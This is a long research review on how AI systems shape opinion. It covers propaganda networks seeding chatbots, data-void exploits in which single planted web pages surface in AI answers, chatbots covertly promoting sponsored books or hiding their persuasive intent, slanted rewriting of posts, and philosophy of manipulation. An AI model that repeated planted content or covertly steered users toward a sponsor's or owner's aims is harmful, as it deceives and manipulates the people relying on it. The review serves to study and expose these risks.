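Researchers disagree about how well this works. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions based on the network's claims, repeating each one several times. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, but only four answers did both. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure ones and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

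Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as questions about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. On this account, the chatbot cites a Pravda site because it finds nothing better, and the volume of Pravda articles matters little. The study asked only 13 questions, so it is better evidence about when chatbots cite these sites than about how often they do.

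But someone can create a data void on purpose, such as by coining a term that nobody else has written about. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this by publishing a single web page on each of 56 topics. The planted material appeared in 31% of the answers from three widely used AI systems. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

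The experiment began with a user who already wanted to know about the topic, so it leaves out the step of making people curious. Guerra and colleagues cite cases in which political activists did this by urging people to search for particular phrases and see for themselves. People who follow such advice may think of what they find as their own research, although someone else chose the question and wrote the only available answer.

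Recent audits of chatbots have had mixed results. The British think tank Demos tested five language models on lurid claims from a fake human rights organisation under EU sanctions, such as the claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Miller writes in *AI Manipulation* that Demos collected 3,000 answers. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of them rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 16.6% endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers.

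NewsGuard and the broadcaster NPR compared chatbots with ordinary web searches in an audit described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Six chatbots answered 30 questions based on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. They failed completely less often than search engines did. A search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the results themselves. The comparison matters because most people who stop using a chatbot would use a search engine instead, and that can retrieve the same planted pages.

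Slanted material can also enter training data without anyone planting it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, a language with relatively little text online. Schroeder and colleagues describe a study in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made language models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. Chatbots also give more positive answers about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, according to research that NPR cites. A government that controls its press can therefore influence chatbots by publishing for its own citizens.

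### Rewriting what people post

Even a crowd of real people can give a false impression of public opinion if an AI system rewrites what they post. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it has since discontinued. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models improve human-written posts about subjects such as abortion, atheism and feminism. They told the models to preserve each writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with posts whose position was known.

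All the models shifted posts in a consistent direction on most subjects. They tended to push posts towards feminism and gun control, and against atheism and the death penalty. More emphatic wording alone would not explain this, because it would have pushed supporters and opponents further apart. The edits also did not always match the opinions the models gave when asked directly. For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism but tended to push posts against it. Software produced the scores, so they do not show whether human readers would notice the change.

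A platform's instructions to its chatbot can also produce a slant. X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the chatbot Grok adds context to a post. X has published the instructions it gives Grok, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature and test it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Another language model classified the 1,170 statements Grok produced. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of the statements agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, more than half agreed with the post and 4% opposed it.

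The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance largely disappeared when they removed the one that, in the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, told Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". That phrase does not mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have intended this effect. The test covered only one subject, but it shows that a platform can change the slant of its explanations by editing a sentence.

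To study how small changes might add up, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a model of opinion dynamics, which is the study of how people's opinions change as they influence one another. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by combining the one they started with and the ones they see in other people's posts:

new opinion = *s* × starting opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion in the posts they see

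The number *s*, between 0 and 1, is a person's stubbornness. Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0.5, which is neutral, and everyone's stubbornness is 0.2. An AI system edits every post, moving the opinion in it a tenth of the way towards 1, so the first edit turns 0.5 into 0.55.

| Round | Opinion people hold | Opinion in their edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.586 |
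| 2 | 0.569 | 0.612 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.631 |
| Eventually | 0.643 | 0.679 |

People respond to the edited posts and write slightly more favourable ones, which the AI system edits again. Their opinions stop moving at 0.643, because their starting opinions keep pulling them back. The total shift is 0.143, nearly three times the effect of a single edit. If *r* is the fraction of the distance that each edit covers (here 0.1), the general formula for this simple case is:

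final shift = first shift × (1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*)

Amplification depends on how stubborn people are. If stubbornness were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the final shift would be only 0.031, less than the effect of one edit.

The researchers also simulated a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits based on how one of the language models had changed posts. When 60% of users had their posts edited, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit, the largest result across a range of assumptions. In the simple formula, a multiple that large requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning people give at least nine times as much weight to others' posts as to their own starting opinion. The total shift can also still be small if the average effect of a single edit is small.

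The changes to posts and the slant in Grok's explanations were measured in the output of real AI systems, but the amplification comes only from mathematics and simulation. The simulation used a real network with invented opinions and stubbornness for its users, and the model assumes that people always move towards the opinions they see. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that experiments with people support the standard version of the model, which has no AI system in it. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, say that work to connect such models more closely to data is still under way. Röttger and colleagues provide some direct support for one step, having found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers slightly further than the writers' own did. Their experiment did not test whether those readers would then influence others, which the amplification requires.

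## Hidden influence compared with open persuasion

The persuasion knowledge model suggests that people resist influence less when they do not recognise it, which would make hidden persuasion more effective than open argument. But a persuader who argues openly can do so at length, present a lot of evidence and answer objections, and AI systems have become very good at all of this.

### AI against expert persuaders

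*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Most of the human persuaders were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

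| Persuader | Number | Shift in agreement, relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 6 models | about 12.9 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

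The AI systems' advantage came mainly from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims they made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed opinions more. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

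Slowing the AI changed the pace of the conversation as well as the number of claims, so this experiment alone cannot show that the claims were what persuaded people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) provide better evidence in *Just the Facts*. They had an AI system argue against conspiracy theories with people who believed them, and removed possible causes of its success one at a time. The effect persisted when they halved the length of the replies or replaced the dialogue with a single message addressing the person's own reasons. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to avoid facts and evidence.

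Open persuasion can also affect what people do. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

Nobody told participants in these experiments whether they were talking to a person or a machine. But their partner was plainly arguing for something, so they could recognise the attempt to persuade them.

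### Whether concealment helps

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* compares hidden and open versions of the same sales effort. Its 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, each chose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would have led 20% of people to pick a sponsored one. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it also promoted them without disclosing this, 61.2% did. A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced that only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

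In another version, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro told the chatbot to hide its intent. Only 15% of participants then reported any bias, compared with 22% when the chatbot promoted books without that instruction. But the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%, presumably because a chatbot that must not seem to be selling can't promote books as strongly.

A free e-book is a minor choice, and people may resent influence in politics that they would tolerate in a shop. However, Costello and colleagues got a similar result with conspiracy theories. They told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and it was about as persuasive as when they presented it as neutral. They chose group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

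People seem to respond more to what they think a source's aim is than to the fact that it has one. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Telling participants in a short message that the model was biased against their own party made it 28% less persuasive. Exposing the technique can have a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who saw on-screen notices about manipulative tactics during a conversation moved 3.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw no notices.

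A persuader may gain little by hiding an aim that the audience would accept. Concealment should matter more when the audience would reject the aim or the methods.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot instructed to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

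Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This is the strongest evidence that hidden persuasion through an everyday chatbot has little effect. It doesn't show that concealment weakened the arguments, because the two treatments also differed in how much persuasion they contained. The open conversation was about the policy from the start, whereas the stealthy chatbot could address it only once the subject came up.

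The hidden effect is about one-eleventh of the open one, and differences in how much people discussed the policy could alone explain this. The same average would result if one person in eleven had a hidden conversation as persuasive as the open one and the policy never came up with the others. It would also result if everyone discussed the policy at length and the hidden arguments were only one-eleventh as effective. Counting how often the topic arose, and with whom, would help to separate these explanations.

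The topic may not have come up often. In surveys cited in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for information about elections range from 8% to 40%, and a single economic policy is a much narrower subject. But a rare topic would also limit anyone who tried this kind of influence outside an experiment. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation.

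The experiment tested hidden argument, not control over the ideas and facts that people encounter. The chatbot responded when the policy came up and did not decide what else its users read or thought about. A system that shapes what people encounter can influence their views on a policy even if the policy never comes up. For example, a news assistant could include a factory closure in its summary every morning, never mention tariffs, and leave its user to conclude that the country needs them.

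### Getting people to listen

A message's total influence depends on how many people it reaches and how much it persuades each of them. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Simon also considers it difficult to get someone's attention, but harder still to change a view they already hold.

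Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI can beat champion debaters in experiments and still have no visible effect on elections because participants have agreed to pay attention, while voters can ignore a message. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 US midterms, only 1.7% replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied, or two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

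Another firm sent over 3 million texts and got about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If each conversation had moved opinion by 12.9 points, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average shift would have been only about 0.15 points per text sent. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional methods, but not dramatically so.

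Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because most of that money went to advertisements rather than conversations, and other influences on an election could easily mask a small effect. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* mentions voter discontent and advertisements too absurd to believe. It also reports that three China-linked networks on X got most of their attention from their own circles.

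Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AI systems that control a platform's recommendations, and the exposure argument is much weaker for those systems. People open a feed to see what their friends are doing and a writing assistant to finish a document. The ranking or the suggestions can affect what they see without their agreeing to discuss politics. People can also come across AI summaries in search results without setting out to consult an AI system, and 65% of Americans say this happens at least sometimes.

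An audit described on CITP Blog shows how such a system can shape context without being asked to. Just before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two other language models rated the answers for partisan slant, with the memory setting hidden. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT openly recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary and do not cover the answers' effect on users.

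Wide reach does not guarantee influence either. In an experiment from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, informational conversations with a model that had not been told to take a side had no detectable effect on opinion, while explicit advocacy did. Answers that lean towards a user's existing views may also entrench opinions more than they change them. Still, a feed would only have to move each of its users by 0.15 points to match the texting campaign's hypothetical average.

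### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The main experiments on open persuasion, hidden persuasion and context shaping measured quite different things.

| Influence | Exposure | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument by AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | One conversation, median 14 minutes | Agreement with a policy, 0 to 100 | About 12.9 points |
| Open argument by AI (Velez and colleagues) | One conversation | Attitude to an economic policy | 0.36 SD |
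| Hidden argument by AI (Velez and colleagues) | Eight weeks of chatbot use | Attitude to an economic policy | 0.034 SD |
| Undisclosed promotion by a chatbot (Salvi and colleagues) | One shopping session | Choosing a sponsored book | 34 percentage points more than listing it first |
| Sponsored books listed first by a chatbot (Salvi and colleagues) | One shopping session | Choosing a sponsored book | 7 percentage points above chance |
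| Slanted writing assistant (Jakesch and colleagues) | One short essay | Opinion of social media | 0.19 to 0.22 SD |
| X's algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | About seven weeks | Views on policy and current events | 0.12 SD |
| Feeds reordered to reduce hostility (Stray and colleagues) | Six months | Affective polarisation | 0.027 SD |

The effects in this table can't be reliably ranked by size. A standard deviation depends on how much the people in a sample disagree to begin with, and a change on a yes-or-no question depends on how many of them were near the dividing line. Even within the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation had about 11 times the effect of the hidden arguments in standard deviations but about 21 times in percentage points, although rounding may account for part of that difference.

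The outcomes also differ in how easily they change, since most people care less about which free book they get than about which party they support. Everyone in a persuasion experiment had the conversation, whereas the average effect of a feed includes people who scrolled past most of the relevant posts.

What changes attitudes most may not change behaviour most. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the paper also shows that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act.

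Comparisons within a single experiment are safer, but they differ on which kind of influence is stronger. In the bookshop, actively promoting a book influenced shoppers far more than putting it first. In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, suggestions that appeared as people wrote influenced them more than a list of the same arguments did. This may be because the writers were producing their own arguments, while the shoppers only had to pick a book.

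### Whether small effects build up

A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would matter more if it were repeated every month and each shift lasted. Follow-up surveys suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In a US election experiment, about a third did, one of the researchers, David Rand, told AFP (*AI chatbots can influence voters*, Vanguard, 2025).

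Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Whether repeated influence builds up depends on how much of each shift is left when the next one arrives. If every exposure has the same effect and the same share of it survives until the next exposure, the total levels off at:

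total effect = effect of one exposure / (1 − share remaining)

With one exposure a month and 40% of each shift remaining after a month, the total levels off at 1.67 times the effect of a single exposure. If the shifts fade steadily at the same rate but the exposures are daily, about 97% of each shift remains the next day, and the total levels off at about 33 times the effect of one. A daily push of 0.01 standard deviations would then add up to 0.33, nearly as much as the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment. This generously assumes that every exposure has the same effect, when the thirtieth mention of an idea probably moves people less than the first.

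Shifts in opinion do not seem to fade at a steady rate. If 60% of what was left disappeared each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% did, with a margin of error from 3% to 26%. If some part of every shift is permanent, even rare exposures could add up over many years, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

Opposing information can also undo a shift in belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Belief rose substantially, but later corrections reversed the increase. A single hidden persuader can't usually prevent such corrections. A system that selects most of what someone reads could leave them out, so its influence might last longer even if each item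 had only a small effect.

Influence usually grows over time only if it changes what happens next. X's algorithm did this by leading people to follow new accounts, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. A chatbot with a memory might do something similar. If a user's opinion shifts slightly and this shows in their questions, the chatbot's later answers may lean further in the same direction.

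Familiarity could add to this. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a language model over repeated sessions and volunteered more about themselves, though the study can't show whether one caused the other. But more personal information doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more persuasive. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background made little difference.

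### What attitude questions miss

Most of these experiments measured how strongly people supported something, not what they were thinking about when they answered. They would therefore miss a change like the one that participant P4 described to Bhat and colleagues, in which the reasons for a view changed but the view stayed the same. Such a change can matter later. Suppose two people both rate a tariff 5 out of 7, one because it might save a local factory and the other because it might punish a rival country. If the factory closes anyway, they will probably react differently.

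Belief ratings can also change without a matching change in what people say. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, AI systems could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But conversations that debunked a theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while conversations that promoted one had little effect.

The eight-week experiment therefore shows that hidden arguments barely changed people's position on one policy, but its attitude measures cannot show whether those people now think of different things when the policy comes up. Researchers could test this by asking randomly assigned groups to list whatever comes to mind about a subject before rating it, then comparing the lists. In a similar test, Jakesch and colleagues found that slanted assistants changed which topics appeared in essays, but the suggestions were on the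 screen while people wrote. In a stricter test, the same people would write about the subject again a week later, without the assistant.

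## Whether a steered thought is still the thinker's own

A writing assistant can change someone's reasons for a view while leaving that person to do all the reasoning. Philosophers ask whether the resulting thought is still the person's own and whether the influence was manipulation. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because ownership depends on the person and manipulation depends largely on whoever exerted the influence.

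### A boy and a writer

In Plato's *Meno*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* dates to about 385 BCE, Socrates claims that what people call learning is really recollection. To demonstrate this to Meno, he questions one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy answers four feet, but that square would have an area of 16 square feet. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits he doesn't know.

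Socrates starts again with four of the original squares, arranged as one large square. He draws a diagonal across each, and the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves, twice as many as an original square, so its area is eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of an original square, about 2.83 feet. Socrates asks whether the boy's answers came out of his own head, and Meno agrees that they were all the boy's own.

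Meno gives the boy too much credit. The boy counted the halves, but Socrates thought of the diagonals and drew them, and for most of the final stage the boy only says yes. Socrates doesn't think the boy knows the result yet. He compares the boy's new opinions to a dream, and expects them to become knowledge if people keep asking the boy the same questions in different forms.

Suppose a writer, like those in the autocomplete experiments, has no firm opinion on whether social media is good for society. The writing assistant's owner wants the writer to conclude that it is. Whenever the writer pauses, the assistant suggests a true point in favour, such as that social media keeps distant relatives in touch or brings customers to small shops. The writer rejects two suggestions that seem exaggerated, adds a story about a cousin abroad, and concludes that social media does more good than harm.

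Socrates and the assistant's owner both know what conclusion they want the other person to reach, and both control what that person considers next. The boy and the writer agree to each step, and the writer probably feels in control throughout, as most of the real writers did.

### Standing by a thought

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* is the starting point for most modern work on ownership. On his account, a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, they want it to move them to act. An addict who hates the craving can say that "a force other than his own" (quoted by Pomona College) moves him to take the drug, but a contented addict cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that on such accounts, it makes no difference where a person's attitudes came from.

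Frankfurt was writing about desires. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014) point out that wanting to have a belief sounds more like wishful thinking than like ownership. They think a related account by Michael Bratman works better for beliefs. On that account, a belief is a person's own if they have a policy of treating its content as a reason. The writer easily meets that standard, and the boy probably does too, though he has only just followed the argument.

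But the influence may also have affected the standards people use when they reflect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics object that a manipulated person's judgements about their own desires can be as tainted as the desires. For instance, the writer judges each suggestion by a sense of what matters about social media, part of which has just come from earlier suggestions.

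Alfred Mele illustrated the problem with a story in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly erase her values and give her a copy of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Nothing in her present state of mind distinguishes her from Ann, so if Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't, as Mele believes, the difference must lie in their histories. Frankfurt held that a person's history doesn't matter in this way.

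The story is a strong objection to ignoring history altogether, but it doesn't settle the writer's case. The brainwashers removed the values Beth would have used to object, while the writer still has every value and memory they had before opening the document.

### Finding out how the thought arose

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, accepts that nobody is self-made and tries to distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, this lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

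Beth fails, because her old self would have fought the brainwashers. The boy seems to pass, since he watched the whole process and heard Socrates announce it. Whether a writer passes depends on how that writer feels about being steered. Participant P2, who noticed drifting from a neutral starting point and was content with that, might pass, while someone who would be furious to learn of the owner's instructions would not. Two people could therefore write the same essay from the same suggestions, and only one would own its conclusion.

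Another difficulty is that people can object to a process and still value its result. A pianist may hate how a cruel teacher made her practise but love being able to play. Similarly, a writer might resent the assistant for steering her but still value the sound argument it helped her find.

Christman leaves open whether his account applies to beliefs. It may work better for beliefs in one respect, because the history of a belief can be evidence about whether it is true. A writer who learns that the assistant would have suggested only favourable points should become less confident, even if they don't mind the selection, just as a reader should on finding out how an editor picked the facts. The boy has no such reason to doubt his conclusion, even though Socrates planned the whole conversation, because he can count the halves again and the count doesn't depend on why anyone drew the lines.

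The most important difference between the two cases is that a proof contains everything needed to check it, while a judgement about whether the good outweighs the harm relies on having seen a fair sample of both. In practice, people may not correct for an unfair sample. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues told writers that their assistant was biased, the assistant's effect on their opinions didn't shrink. A person who keeps an opinion after such a warning may accept how it arose, but could equally be showing selection neglect, so keeping it is poor evidence that the opinion is their own.

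### Stability and reasons

Sayre-McCord and Smith propose that a belief is a person's own if it is robust, meaning it would remain stable through new experience, information and reflection. The cause of the stability doesn't matter. In one of their examples, a mother is sure her son is a responsible supermarket employee and would explain away any evidence to the contrary. Her belief is irrational, but it is characteristic of her. They distinguish this kind of ownership from autonomy, so their account describes who a person is without settling whether that person is free.

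By this standard, neither the boy nor the writer owns the new conclusion yet. The boy's conclusion is dreamlike, and nobody has shown that a slanted assistant's effect on opinion lasts even a week. But if years of daily suggestions made the writer's view unshakeable, it would become the writer's own, whatever its origin.

Plato cared about what makes a true opinion stable. Later in the dialogue, Socrates compares true opinions to statues that run away unless they are tied down, and says that we tie an opinion down by working out why it is true. The boy would have done this once he could double a square of any size and explain the method. The writer would do the equivalent by defending the conclusion against someone who raised the points the assistant had left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes modern accounts with a similar emphasis, in which people govern themselves only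 if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, apply such concerns to chatbots. They use "belief offloading" for cases where a system's output helps cause a belief that the person acts on or reasons from, and that continues to guide them. They contrast this with delegation, in which the system collects arguments and the person decides. People can depend on a system in this way, they note, and still feel autonomous. But dependence alone can't threaten ownership, since the boy would never have found the diagonal without Socrates. Guingrich and colleagues leave the minimum requirements for owning a belief to future research.

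### Hidden influence and its rivals

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden in this sense if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The writer's case fits this definition well, because the writer can't see the owner's instruction and the assistant exploits both the pause, when the writer is short of ideas, and the common failure to think about what is missing. Socrates, by contrast, leads the boy openly. If he misleads anyone, it is Meno, who is supposed to be watching for signs of teaching and overlooks the diagonals.

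Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) raises a difficulty for this view. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are familiar kinds of manipulation, and their targets can hardly miss them. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. That account fits a chatbot that pleads with its user to stay, but not a grey suggestion that the writer can freely ignore.

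Noggle's own 1996 account suits context shaping better. He defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Attention also has an ideal, and people fall short of it when they dwell on things that matter less to their choice. An assistant can therefore manipulate a writer with true statements by drawing too much attention to one side.

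Philosophers disagree about whose ideals determine whether an influence is manipulative. Suppose the assistant's owner sincerely believes that the benefits of social media are what matter and that people pay too little attention to them. By the owner's standards, the suggestions direct the writer's attention to what matters, so they aren't manipulative on Noggle's 1996 view, though they still could be on versions that use an objective standard.

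Another dispute is over whether changing a person's surroundings counts as manipulation. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word for changes to someone's mind, not changes to their situation. Context shaping is hard to classify by that distinction. Noggle points to *Othello*, where Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. Iago changes only the surroundings, but he does it to change what Othello believes. In Massimo Renzo's account, manipulators use their targets' ability to reason for their own ends rather than bypassing it. The assistant's owner similarly relies on the writer to supply the cousin and draw the conclusion.

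Even if the writer was manipulated, the conclusion might still be their own. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and so has less to do with autonomy than most philosophers assume. Her critics reply that false information makes people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, and that this is a loss of autonomy.

### Whether any arrangement is neutral

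Something has to come first in every feed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, made the same point about canteens, where some dish must be at eye level. A surgeon likewise has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate, a 10% death rate, or both in some order. Some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they hear about survival. Some defenders of nudges conclude that deliberately choosing an arrangement can't be manipulative, because there is no neutral one.

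The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so packed that passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him. By the same reasoning, a platform can't justify ranking posts to favour its owner's candidate by pointing out that it had to rank them somehow.

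The story shows that intent matters, but it doesn't help an honest platform choose which order to use, or help with an owner who means well. Requiring transparency would expose a secret aim, but knowing about an influence often doesn't weaken it, as with the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment.

People have more control when an arrangement is contestable, meaning that they can challenge it and get a different one. The writers in the experiments could refuse any suggestion but couldn't ask what the assistant was leaving out. A feed that let its users switch to another ranking, or an assistant with a button for the best opposing points, would be easier to contest. The boy had a little of this power, since Socrates changed his approach when the boy said he didn't know. But people can contest only what they notice, and they have little reason to ask for opposing points if they think they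 have already seen them.

Another test is whether the process tracks the truth, meaning that it would have led to a different conclusion if the facts had been different. Socrates lets the boy's wrong answers stand until arithmetic shows they are wrong, and if the tilted square had not been twice the size of the original, counting the halves would have shown it. The assistant would have suggested points in favour of social media whatever its effects on society. This test separates the two cases most clearly, and the order of the steps need not be neutral, provided it depends on the evidence. The test is harder to apply to questions of value, where people disagree about what a correct answer would be.

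An influence that tracks the truth can still be disrespectful. A health chatbot might secretly arrange accurate evidence so that people with doubts about a vaccine reach the conclusion the evidence supports. Its users would end up with true beliefs, but its makers would still have treated reasons as what Mills calls "causal levers". Many people would object to that even if they were grateful for the result.

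### Improving what people encounter

Neil Levy is more favourable to such projects. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), he argues that people depend on others for most of what they know, and usually respond sensibly to the cues around them. They go wrong mainly because those cues are polluted, for instance by fake experts. Levy also regards many nudges as implicit recommendations. Someone who treats the top search result as a recommendation is responding to evidence, so a ranking that puts reliable sources first gives that person a reason instead of bypassing their reasoning.

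This is a good answer to the idea that people would be free if their surroundings were left alone, since advertisers and propagandists already shape those surroundings. But it justifies shaping what people encounter only when the cues are honest. The slanted assistant also makes implicit recommendations. The writer reasonably assumes these are the points most worth considering, but they are the ones that serve the assistant's owner. A platform that can clean up a feed can also pollute it, and users usually can't tell which it is doing.

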